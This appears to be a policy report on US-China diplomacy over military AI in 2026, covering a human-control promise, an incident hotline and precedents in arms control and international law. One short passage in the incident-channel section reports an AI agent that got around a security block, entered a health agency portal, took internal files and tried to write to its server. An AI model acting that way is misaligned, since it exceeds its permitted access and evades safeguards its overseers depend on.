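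If 30 small drones are about to hit a warship within a minute, the captain can switch the defences to automatic, and the computer will track the drones, rank them and fire without further approval. If every shot is a military decision, this breaks the first rule, unless switching on the system counts as involvement in every shot that follows. It doesn't break the second rule, because nobody would call shooting down a small drone a major military action. Navies have used automatic guns such as the American Phalanx for decades and won't give them up because of remarks in a television interview. It is therefore very unlikely that either military thinks it has accepted a strict reading of "any military decisions".

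If one country opened a war by firing 200 missiles at the other's air bases, that would be a major action on any definition, and every version of the rule would require a person to be involved. But the promise also constrains the two governments least in this case, because neither is known to want a computer that can start a war by itself. It would still allow software to make many of the choices. A president could take a minute to approve a plan in which a decision-support system had chosen the targets, timing and routes, and a human would still have been involved.

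The harder cases lie in between. An armed drone might misread a patrol boat's turn and fire a single missile. The first rule forbids this unless a person took part in the decision. The second seems to allow it, since firing one missile at a small boat is a minor action at the time and becomes major only if the other side shoots back and the fighting spreads. A rule limited to major actions could therefore miss the accident people most fear from autonomous weapons. Defining "major" by the target would help more than defining it by the action's size. For instance, the two countries could agree that no machine may fire on the other's crewed ships or aircraft without a person's approval. Nothing public suggests that they have discussed this.

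Human involvement can also be a weak safeguard, as a recent American case suggests. On 19 September CNN reported that US forces on patrol in international waters had prepared to intercept and board a merchant ship because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying nuclear material. At the last moment an officer rechecked the report and discovered that an analyst had produced it with help from a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CCTV retold the story to its Chinese audience two weeks later. Humans were involved throughout, so the operation would have satisfied Bessent's first rule even if the boarding had gone ahead. Several people passed the mistake on before one caught it, though that catch is the best argument for having the rule.

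The American terminology adds another uncertainty. Trump's order replaced "AI" with "SI", short for super intelligence, so in Washington the term now covers AI of every kind. Elsewhere, it usually means a machine far more capable than any person. A Chinese official could therefore agree that super intelligence must not be autonomous in major military actions, while assuming that this didn't apply to drones already in service. If the presidents used Trump's term in Shenzhen, they may have approved the same wording but understood it to cover different systems.

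### Did Xi agree to it?

No Chinese text confirms Bessent's account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Yang and Wang's fuller Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), has the same sentence. Neither article mentions weapons, armed forces or military decisions in connection with AI.

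Both versions attribute that sentence to Xi alone, as advice to the two countries. The only agreement Xinhua reports between the two sides is an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", the slogan that the presidents adopted in May. In the Chinese version, but not the English one, Trump also proposes more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The ministry's September compromise apparently still held, with Trump using "super intelligence" and Xi using "artificial intelligence".

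Bessent's interview is the only known American source for the wording. The White House does not appear to have published the same wording, and China's foreign ministry does not appear to have responded to him.

Bessent's record gives some reason to believe him. China confirmed the AI dialogue within days of his speaking publicly about it in May, and confirmed a channel within days of his speaking about the incident hotline in September. Chinese silence is also weak evidence that nothing happened. After Lima, Beijing's main readout left out a general passage on military AI that Xi had accepted, yet CCTV was still reminding viewers of that passage in October 2026. A general promise of human control would also fit what Xi has said since September.

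There are also reasons to doubt Bessent's account. China's confirmation in September was weaker than his announcement, and the White House had overstated Beijing's acceptance of "super intelligence". This time two weeks have passed without any confirmation. Bessent also changed his wording within one interview, which is odd if he was reporting an agreed sentence. The presidents probably talked about keeping humans in control, and Xi probably approved. It is much less certain that Xi accepted a rule about military decisions, and nobody outside the two governments can know which of Bessent's versions Xi would recognise as accurate.

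The Lima statement's promise of human control was narrower than the one from Shenzhen, but both governments published it in the same words. An American diplomat can therefore quote the Lima promise to a Chinese one, but would have to quote the US Treasury Secretary for the Shenzhen promise.

### Why the Treasury?

Finance ministers don't usually announce limits on the use of force, but Bessent handles the subject because he negotiates with He on trade, and the two governments currently do most of their serious business through that channel. Bessent said in November that he had begun the new AI dialogue on Trump's instructions, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026).

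The Treasury also had a practical interest in advanced AI before the talks began. In May it was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software, because new models such as Anthropic's Mythos were far more capable than earlier ones. It was also consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, The Daily Signal reported. This may explain why Bessent's agenda has been about model testing, cyberattacks and non-state actors, which are the AI problems a finance ministry encounters.

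China has also changed which department handles the subject. Its foreign ministry led the delegation in Geneva in 2024, but in September 2026 the ministry's spokesman treated a question about an AI hotline as a trade question and referred the reporter to another department. He Lifeng and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, attended the presidents' talks in both Washington and Shenzhen. None of the four Chinese officials whom Yang and Wang named as attending the Shenzhen meeting was from the defence ministry.

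Bessent and He meet often and can take a proposal straight to their presidents, whereas the experts who gathered in Geneva met only once. But the arrangement also exposes AI to disputes over tariffs and chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to tighten China's access to advanced chips. Bessent insisted in his CNBC interview that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but he said this between answers about chip sales and "dangerous" Chinese models.

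The larger weakness is that neither negotiator commands any forces. If the United States has accepted the rule on military decisions that Bessent described, the Pentagon will have to define which decisions are major and what counts as involvement, and then write this into orders. CCTV reported that early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy memorandum for an "AI-first" force and spoke of winning the race in military AI. The strategy doesn't contradict Bessent, because a military can adopt AI quickly and still keep people in charge of its decisions.

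### How the incident channel would work

Very little is public about the channel beyond its purpose. Bessent said in November that it would let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Mercer pointed out in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments also have not published a definition of a serious incident.

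Accounts differ on whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, an American think tank, said on a CCTV programme in early October that he understood it was already running. A month later, according to Sputnik, Bessent said in a speech that the two countries were setting it up. Bessent is closer to the matter and spoke later, so the channel was probably unfinished in November. Officials may already have exchanged contact details and been able to call each other, in which case both men were right.

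The negotiators seem to have civilian incidents in mind. EconoTimes paraphrased Bessent as referring to incidents involving a country's "models". In June, for example, an OpenAI agent that was gathering Australian medical data got around a security block, entered a portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September, according to CCTV.

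Suppose the same agent had broken into a hospital network belonging to the Chinese army. Beijing would see an intrusion from an American company's computers and would have to decide whether the US government had ordered it. A message from Washington within the hour, explaining that a commercial system had gone wrong, might prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. To be believed, Washington would have to include evidence Beijing could check, such as the agent's activity records, which it would need to get quickly from the company. The channel will be useful only if officials have prepared for this, and the published statements don't show how far they have got.

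It is also unclear whether the channel would handle a military accident. If an American drone fired on a Chinese patrol boat by mistake, the call could go through the AI channel, because a machine had failed. It could also go through the military crisis arrangements, which the two armed forces had not yet put into a memorandum as of September. Taking an hour to work out which office to call would defeat the purpose of both. Officials could settle this by telling each office to pass such calls to the other, and they may have done so privately.

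### The November session and Miami

It is unclear whether the exchange that both governments promised for November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as due. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and He Lifeng attended the presidents' meeting there, so the two governments may count that discussion as the exchange. By early December, neither appeared to have announced a separate session or published an agenda or list of participants. After the Geneva talks in 2024, each side had at least published who led its delegation and what it had complained about.

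The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, for the fourth time in 2026, when Trump hosts the G20 leaders at his Doral golf club in Miami. Officials have described the meeting's business as trade. Trump and Xi have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country, and they must decide what to do about the tariff truce, which they extended by only two months in September. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view", AsiaOne reported.

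In Miami, Trump and Xi could also publish a shared sentence on military AI. It would fit naturally in the action plan they agreed to draw up in Shenzhen, though Xinhua reported neither a deadline for the plan nor any decision to include AI in it.

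## Which other pairs of governments have taken up military AI?

Outside the American-Chinese talks, governments have issued more written statements about military AI with their partners than with their rivals. Britain, France and the United States jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and China and Russia mentioned military AI in joint statements in 2024, 2025 and 2026. American and Russian officials touched on the subject in July 2021 but announced no commitment. India and Pakistan are not known to have made any commitment on military AI, although they have exchanged nuclear information every year since 1992.

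Partners give up little by making such promises. Britain was not worried that a French computer would launch missiles at London, so France's promise of human control made Britain no safer and required very little of France. A government dealing with a rival has to consider what it would give up and whether the other side would cheat. A limited statement agreed by rivals can therefore matter more than a thorough one agreed by partners.

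### Britain, France and the United States

On 29 July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The three allies made the promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises two other nuclear-weapon states, China and Russia.

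The allies introduced the promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they were describing what they already did. The paper never mentions AI, but readers connect the promise with it because AI is the technology most likely to take over such tasks.

The allies wrote it largely for other countries to adopt. It was one of nine measures they proposed as a basis for what the conference might endorse, in a paper where they also told Russia to stop its "dangerous nuclear rhetoric". The conference endorsed none of them, because Russia blocked the final document that August over passages about the occupied Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia. China later endorsed only the narrower Lima wording.

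### China and France

France could have asked China for the same promise when Xi visited Paris in May 2024. China and France are neither allies nor direct military rivals, which might have made the subject easier to raise. Xi and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance, pledging to take "effective measures to address the potential and actual risks" of the technology, according to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024).

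In Xinhua's summary, the two presidents came closest to military matters when they called for international cooperation to ensure "international security, stability, and respect for sovereignty and fundamental rights". They also agreed to help developing countries defend themselves against cyber threats, including those that involve AI. Otherwise they dealt with civilian questions such as personal data and flexible regulation. Neither Xinhua's summary nor *Highlights of the four joint statements released by China and France* (Zhao, 2024), a summary for China Daily, mentions weapons, armed forces or nuclear decisions. This suggests that if Macron asked for a clause on human control, he probably didn't get it.

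Little seems to have followed the declaration. Macron visited China in December 2025, and the two governments recalled the declaration in the preamble to their *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) but added nothing to it on AI.

### China and Russia

Chinese and Russian officials discussed military AI at a meeting in Beijing some time before May 2024. They held "a detailed exchange of assessments" of how armed forces use the technology, compared their doctrines, and agreed to coordinate more closely in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on 'military use of artificial intelligence'* attributes these details to a Russian foreign ministry statement, which did not identify the officials.

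The two presidents, Xi and Vladimir Putin, have been much vaguer. They signed a long joint statement in Beijing on 16 May 2024, two days after Chinese and American officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. The English translation, which the UN circulated with China and Russia's *Letter dated 4 June 2024* (2024), has one phrase on military AI. The two countries encourage "proper handling of the military application of AI" but don't explain what counts as proper.

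Xi and Putin specifically opposed using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to hold back AI in other countries. The Chinese delegation had just made much the same complaint to the Americans in Geneva. Xi and Putin also agreed to hold regular consultations on AI. That August their governments announced a working group, but it covered regulation and industry, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China Russia cooperation in artificial intelligence*.

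A year later, China and Russia issued a joint statement in Moscow, dated 8 May 2025, on global strategic stability, meaning conditions in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first. They sent it to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, with their *Note Verbale dated 15 May 2025* (2025). In one sentence, they note "the need for further cooperation on the issues of military application" of AI, both between themselves and in multilateral bodies, above all the expert group on autonomous weapons.

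That statement did not mention human control over nuclear weapons, although its subject was nuclear danger and Xi had endorsed a promise of such control with Biden less than six months earlier. China and Russia used it to reaffirm the 2022 declaration by all five recognised nuclear powers that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also condemned American missile defences over several paragraphs.

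Russia most likely didn't want such language, which it had resisted before, though neither side may have raised it. Either way, China did not get Russia, its closest nuclear-armed partner, to join a promise that China had already made with the United States, its main rival. That is discouraging for Sun Chenghao's idea of extending the Lima principle to Russia.

Xi and Putin returned to the subject in Beijing on 20 May 2026, the day after a Chinese spokesman confirmed the new AI dialogue with the United States. They "reiterated their intention to develop cooperation on the military application" of AI, according to the translation in TASS's *Russia, China oppose use of AI by individual countries to maintain dominance*. They also objected to countries using AI as a "geopolitical tool", an objection plainly aimed at Washington.

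"Cooperation on the military application" of AI could mean agreeing on a position to take in Geneva, or building and using military systems together. The 2025 wording suggests diplomacy, since it refers to "issues" and names the expert group. The shorter 2026 wording could more easily cover joint work on systems, although the difference may come from the translation. The two countries would not be limiting anything under either reading. Their statements show that they want to act together on military AI, which could make limits harder to negotiate if they oppose the same proposals.

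### The United States and Russia

The United States and Russia, rivals with the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, held talks before all the statements above. Biden and Putin opened a strategic stability dialogue in 2021. Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, and Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, led the delegations at its meetings in July and September, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard project.

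The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Expected to Continue Stability Talks* reports that after the July meeting, a senior State Department official told reporters that, besides arms control, the two sides had touched on space and the strategic implications of AI and cyberspace. This is good evidence that AI came up, but it comes from one anonymous American, and "touched on" suggests a short exchange.

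The delegations met again in Geneva on 30 September and issued a joint statement (Bugos, 2021, *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*). They called their talks "intensive and substantive" and set up two working groups. One was to discuss principles and objectives for future arms control. The other was called "Capabilities and Actions With Strategic Effects", which is broad enough to include AI that finds hidden missiles. But AI was probably a minor topic, since neither group had AI in its name and Russia Matters gave space and cyber technologies as its examples of the emerging risks under discussion.

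The two governments also disagreed about the dialogue's purpose. Russia wanted a "new security equation" covering every weapon that affects strategic stability, nuclear or not, offensive or defensive. This would have included American missile defences, which Washington has long resisted discussing, as the Arms Control Association noted. Such a bargain could have covered AI, but talks on AI would then have been tied to one of the two countries' oldest disputes. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary-general, also wanted arms control to cover AI and autonomous platforms, as well as the shorter-range nuclear weapons that existing treaties left out.

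The working groups had little time to settle any of this because the United States suspended the dialogue after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In May 2024, the State Department's Paul Dean invited Russia to match the allies' promise on human control, which it had still not done. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

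The United States and Russia have probably made no public joint commitment on military AI, since one would have been major news. Lower-level discussions are harder to rule out, because officials from the two countries have met many times since 2022 on other business and could have raised AI without announcing it.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have a stronger practical reason than most pairs to discuss military AI. They are nuclear-armed neighbours, they fought as recently as May 2025, and their leaders would have very little time to interpret an attack. Both are also adding AI to their conventional forces. India set up a Defence AI Council under its defence minister in 2019. In February 2026, Pakistan's air force operated crewed aircraft alongside strike drones and loitering munitions in an exercise called Golden Eagle. *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (Khan,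 2026) includes these examples.

Khan, an independent analyst of South Asian security, argues that the two countries could reduce the danger without a broad arms control treaty. They would start by publicly reaffirming that humans will keep control of nuclear launches. They would also set up a channel for drone incidents. Each military would require a second confirmation before its automated air defences widened their list of targets during an ambiguous alert. The two countries would also agree informally not to launch cyber operations against equipment connected to nuclear command.

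India has already made the declaration by itself. On 24 February, India (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament that using AI in nuclear command and control "raises questions" and that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans." Like the Lima sentence, this covers only the decision to use the weapons. India was also stating its own policy to the whole conference, and did not ask Pakistan to reciprocate.

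Pakistan is one of the more vocal supporters of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which India opposes. But Khan finds that neither government has shown any support for letting machines make nuclear decisions. A joint pledge against this would therefore require little of either, and the obstacle seems to be India's reluctance to make this kind of deal with Pakistan at all. Pakistan has proposed mutual nuclear restraint since the 1990s, and India has consistently refused, saying that China is its main threat, according to Dawn's *Gen Mirza seeks reciprocal steps from India for nuclear risk reduction*. The threat from China is a serious reason to refuse limits on missiles, which India might need against it, but a weak reason to refuse Pakistan a promise that India has already made to everyone.

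India has also been wary of making the promise through the UN. In December 2025, it abstained on a General Assembly resolution that urged states to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions and to publish their policies on doing so. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, attributes the abstention to concern that the text neglected the security of nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan is also outside the treaty, so a pledge between the two countries would avoid that problem.

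India and Pakistan have kept up more demanding exchanges even when relations were very bad. Under a 1988 agreement, neither may attack the other's nuclear installations, and every 1 January each tells the other where its installations are. Diplomats hand over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities*, 2026). The January 2026 exchange, less than eight months after the fighting, was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

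India and Pakistan also warn each other of ballistic missile tests, under an agreement that their foreign secretaries signed in Islamabad on 3 October 2005. India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (2005) reproduces the agreement's standard notification form. The government planning a test fills in the dates between which it will launch and confirms that the launch site, flight path and impact area follow the agreed rules. Either country can leave with six months' written notice, according to the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing*.

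Under both arrangements, each government has to send the other something simple, and the other can tell if it doesn't arrive. If no list comes on 1 January, the other government knows that day. Neither country has to describe how its weapons work. A pledge of human control has no delivery date, and a government could break it by changing some software without its neighbour finding out. Of Khan's proposals, the drone channel is most like what India and Pakistan already do, because it would deal with events that both sides can see.

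The missile agreement also shows how easily newer weapons fall outside such arrangements. It does not cover surface-to-air missiles or cruise missiles, which are powered throughout their flight and can manoeuvre. Pakistan had tested its first cruise missile less than two months before the signing, and India tested two surface-to-air missiles on the day of the signing. A Pakistani embassy official told the Arms Control Association that the agreement's limited scope reflected reservations on both sides, and hoped that the two countries would gradually move towards fuller commitments.

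In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. India took two days to publicly blame a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan did not retaliate. If the two governments set up a drone channel of the kind Khan proposes, they would have to explain incidents over it within minutes, perhaps while automated air defences were already firing.

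## What forms can an agreement take, and how have earlier ones fared?

The form of an agreement determines whether a promise is legally binding, who can read it and how easily a later government can drop it. India and Pakistan exchange missile warnings under a signed agreement that either can leave only after six months' notice. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI rests on one television interview. Several other forms lie between these two.

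An agreement's form has been a poor predictor of its results. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents took thousands of nuclear weapons out of service without a treaty, through commitments each announced in a speech. New START, a ratified treaty with inspections, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

### When a promise is binding

Whether an agreement between two states is binding under international law depends on whether they shared an intention to take on legal duties. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements in 2026. *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026) sets them out in full. Under these conclusions, a sentence declaring that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the question. *Non-Legally Binding International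 Agreements* (Fife, 2026) explains that the drafters added "normally" because another part of the text, such as a clause on settling disputes, might contradict that sentence. The Commission has left for later the harder question of what evidence to use when a text doesn't state whether it is binding.

A government's later account of what it intended may carry little weight in deciding whether a document is binding, as the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994) shows. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha about a territorial dispute. When Qatar took the dispute to court, Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of negotiations and that its minister had never meant to conclude an agreement. The judges found by 15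 votes to 1 that the minutes were binding, because they listed commitments rather than just summarising a discussion. The judges saw no need to consider what the minister had intended.

A spoken promise can also bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. When Norway later contested the claim, an international court ruled that Ihlen's statement was binding.

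*Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out a similar test for the US government. The parties must intend their undertaking to be legally binding, the undertaking must be significant, and its language must be precise. The regulation gives a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of language that is too vague. A document's title does not decide whether it passes the test, and officials must write down any spoken arrangement that passes.

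The Shenzhen understanding is almost certainly not legally binding. Nobody has suggested that Trump and Xi meant to create legal duties, and neither government has defined a "major" military action or explained what it means for a human to be "involved".

### Six forms, from weakest to strongest

| Form | Whom it binds | Must Washington publish it? | How it ends | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
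| An official's spoken account | Normally nobody | No | Officials stop repeating it | Embarrassment; the other government can deny that it ever agreed |
| Separate readouts | Nobody in law; each government answers politically for its own words | No | A later readout omits it | The other side can quote the government's own text against it |
| Joint statement | Both governments, politically | Usually no legal duty, but both normally release it | Either government disowns it | Loss of trust, and a shared text for critics to quote |
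| Non-binding instrument | Both governments, politically | Often, if it is significant, but not if it rests on Defense Department authority | Either side can stop at any time, whatever notice the text asks for | Loss of trust; the other side may stop cooperating |
| Binding executive agreement | Both states, in international law | Yes, except for classified and some military texts | On the terms in the text, usually after notice | The other state may suspend its own duties or retaliate within legal limits |
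| Ratified treaty | Both states, in international law | Yes | Expiry or formal withdrawal | The same, plus a fight at home with the legislators who approved it |

International law treats an executive agreement and a ratified treaty alike, but the United States approves them differently. A treaty must go to the Senate, a harder process that presidents have mostly avoided. Treaties that went to the Senate make up less than 7 per cent of the international agreements the United States has made since the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023).

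Even if the United States and China signed an AI treaty, neither could sue the other for breaking it unless the treaty had a clause allowing this, because neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A country that broke the treaty would face a response from the other side, and other governments would be reluctant to sign further agreements with it.

The US law on publishing non-binding agreements may not cover one on military AI. Since 2023 the State Department has had to give Congress the text of any non-binding instrument that could significantly affect foreign policy, and to publish most such texts within 120 days of their taking effect. But the law exempts instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*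 (2026) explains. The public would probably get to read a memorandum with China on human control if diplomats concluded it, but this law would not require anyone to release the same memorandum if the Pentagon concluded it with China's defence ministry.

The law is also unclear about spoken understandings. It requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but not non-binding ones, so the Shenzhen understanding may legally remain unwritten. Officials do not always follow even the clear rules. The publisher of the legal website Lawfare is suing the State Department for publishing texts late or not at all, and in August 2026 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

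Negotiators can combine binding and non-binding provisions in one text. Santalova mentions two codes of conduct against piracy and other crime at sea, one for West and Central Africa and one for the western Indian Ocean. Each is expressly non-binding except for a single provision. The Commission's expert on the subject had written that one binding provision makes the whole text a treaty, but he has promised to look at such exceptions. The United States and China could use a mixed text to combine a political promise of human control with a legal duty to report accidents.

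### One sentence in six forms

Bessent said in his television interview that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reported. The draft wordings below are invented to show what officials would have to settle if they wanted to put the promise in a stronger form.

The sentence doesn't need to be drafted if it is only a spoken account. Bessent could word it several ways in one interview because nobody in Beijing had to approve the wording.

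If the two governments issued separate readouts, officials would agree on a phrase beforehand, such as "The two leaders affirmed that humans should be involved in launching major military operations." The Chinese foreign ministry would need a Chinese verb for "involved". *Canyu* (to take part) is a weaker requirement than *kongzhi* (to control). If the two press offices chose their wording separately, one government could promise human participation while the other promised human control.

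A joint statement would remove that option, because both governments would be accountable for the same text. It could read, "The United States and China affirm that a human being should decide whether to launch any major military operation." This sentence does not name the technology, so the dispute over "super intelligence" need not delay it. The negotiators could leave "major" undefined, but they would have to choose between requiring that a human be involved and requiring that a human decide, because either government could cite the wording against the other.

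A non-binding instrument is usually longer and written for the officials who have to carry it out. Its main sentence might read, "The participants intend to ensure that a commander approves each major military operation, knowing its targets and expected effects." Lawyers prefer "participants" and "intend" because "parties" and "shall" suggest a treaty. The two sides would have to define "major", most easily with a list, which could include missile strikes on the other's territory, attacks on crewed ships or aircraft, and cyber operations against nuclear command systems. They would also name an office in each defence ministry to answer questions.

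In a binding executive agreement, the sentence would become a prohibition: "Neither Party shall launch a major military operation against the other unless a person with authority to refuse has approved it." Without the words "against the other", the United States would owe China a legal duty about how it fights Iran. Lawyers would also ask whether, if a president approves a war plan in January, software may launch it in June, and whether missiles may change targets in flight after a general approves a salvo of 200. Both militaries would insist on an exception for shooting down incoming missiles, and would then have to agree on where defence stops and counter-attack begins.

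A ratified treaty could keep that sentence, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, and senators would ask how anyone could detect Chinese violations. The answers would go into annexes, which can be longer than the treaty itself. New START's main text filled 17 pages and its protocol roughly ten times as many, partly because the two sides had to agree on how to count weapons. For example, they counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, no matter how many it could carry. A treaty on human control would need a similar rule for what counts as one decision, such as one approval per target or one per salvo.

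Stronger commitments cover less. Bessent's sentence covers every major operation worldwide, but both armed forces could endorse it without changing anything they do. The executive agreement covers only a short list of attacks on one country, but an officer could violate it, and a military lawyer could warn the officer in advance.

### What confidence-building measures are for

The American and Chinese governments have so far used only the weaker forms of agreement. Lonergan counts the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 as a confidence-building measure. The theory behind such measures assumes that both governments would rather avoid a war but might start one by misreading each other's actions.

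The simplest form of agreement is a promise to give advance notice. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The promise was not legally binding, and the US Code of Federal Regulations cites the Act as its example of a document with only political weight. Once announcements became routine, announced exercises were less frightening. A government secretly preparing to attack would have had to lie three weeks in advance or skip the announcement and alert its neighbours.

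These measures do little to stop a government that wants a crisis. Their record is also hard to judge, because rivals tend to adopt them when relations are already improving, and observers then credit the measures for the improvement.

### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June the two governments agreed on a direct link, which opened on 30 August 1963. They called the agreement a memorandum of understanding, though it was binding. The link was a teleprinter line rather than a telephone, so that each leader could write in his own language and translators could work without rushing.

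The Moscow-Washington hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when American and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the ship. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but not their purpose, and they could check Johnson's explanation against what the planes did next. Operators exchanged test messages every hour to keep the link working.

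American attempts to telephone China in a crisis have gone worse. On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. American diplomats in Beijing spent hours calling Chinese officials who did not pick up. The two defence ministries had no dedicated phone line until 2008.

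The new line did not solve the problem. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China's defence ministry refused and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Chinese officials may have been silent in 2001 because they are unlikely to speak to foreigners in a crisis before the Party leadership has decided what to say. The refusal in 2023 was deliberate. Beijing tends to grant military contact when relations are good and withdraw it in protest, while Washington thinks contact is most necessary when relations are bad. Some Chinese strategists also argue that safety arrangements encourage American forces to operate closer to China's coast by making it safer to do so. If Beijing treats the AI incident channel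 the same way, Beijing could stop answering in the kind of crisis the channel is meant for.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed, blocked and sometimes hit one another. In May 1967, the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. On 25 May 1972, the US Navy Secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed an agreement in Moscow to prevent such incidents.

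The rules barred crews from aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship of the other navy, shining searchlights at its bridge, or manoeuvring through its formation. Ships shadowing others had to keep a safe distance. The Soviets wanted to set that distance in figures, but the Americans preferred to leave it to captains' judgement. Neither side gave up a ship or a patrol area, and the agreement left out submerged submarines, which both navies wanted to keep secret.

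Serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s, by commonly cited American counts. Some still occurred, and in February 1988 two Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters where the governments disagreed about the right of passage. Both navies still had good reason to keep the agreement, because each saw the same collisions and had sailors at risk. Naval officers met every year to review the incidents, usually without publicity. They commanded the ships concerned, so they could act on complaints when they returned home.

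The agreement renews automatically every three years unless one side gives notice. The Geneva talks on AI, by contrast, lapsed in 2024 because nobody arranged a second meeting.

The United States and China adopted rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015, but these have been less successful than the earlier US-Soviet rules. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The Soviet navy gained from mutual restraint because it wanted to sail the world's oceans unmolested, whereas China objects to American patrols near its coast, so making them safer is not obviously in its interest.

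### The withdrawals of 1991

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials feared that the Soviet government could lose control of its nuclear weapons. They worried most about short-range weapons because the Soviet army had scattered them widely. Negotiating a treaty would have taken years, so on 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical ones off its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later.

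The American list included about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads. No legislature voted and neither Bush nor Gorbachev signed a common text, yet this was one of the largest nuclear withdrawals in history. It worked because both leaders already wanted to be rid of these weapons, and each found it easier to act once the other had. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the 2024 Lima statement in similar terms, but Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of weapons.

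The two presidents acted quickly but arranged no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised. Nothing prevented either country from building such weapons again. In February 2026 the American arms control official Thomas DiNanno called Russia's advantage in tactical nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

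### The cyber-espionage pledge of 2015

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, or "knowingly support" such hacking. The two governments published separate accounts of the pledge, as they did when Biden and Xi met in Lima, and created a ministerial dialogue to follow it up. The pledge is the closest precedent for the AI talks because it involved the same two countries, took a similar form and concerned software, which cannot be counted by satellite.

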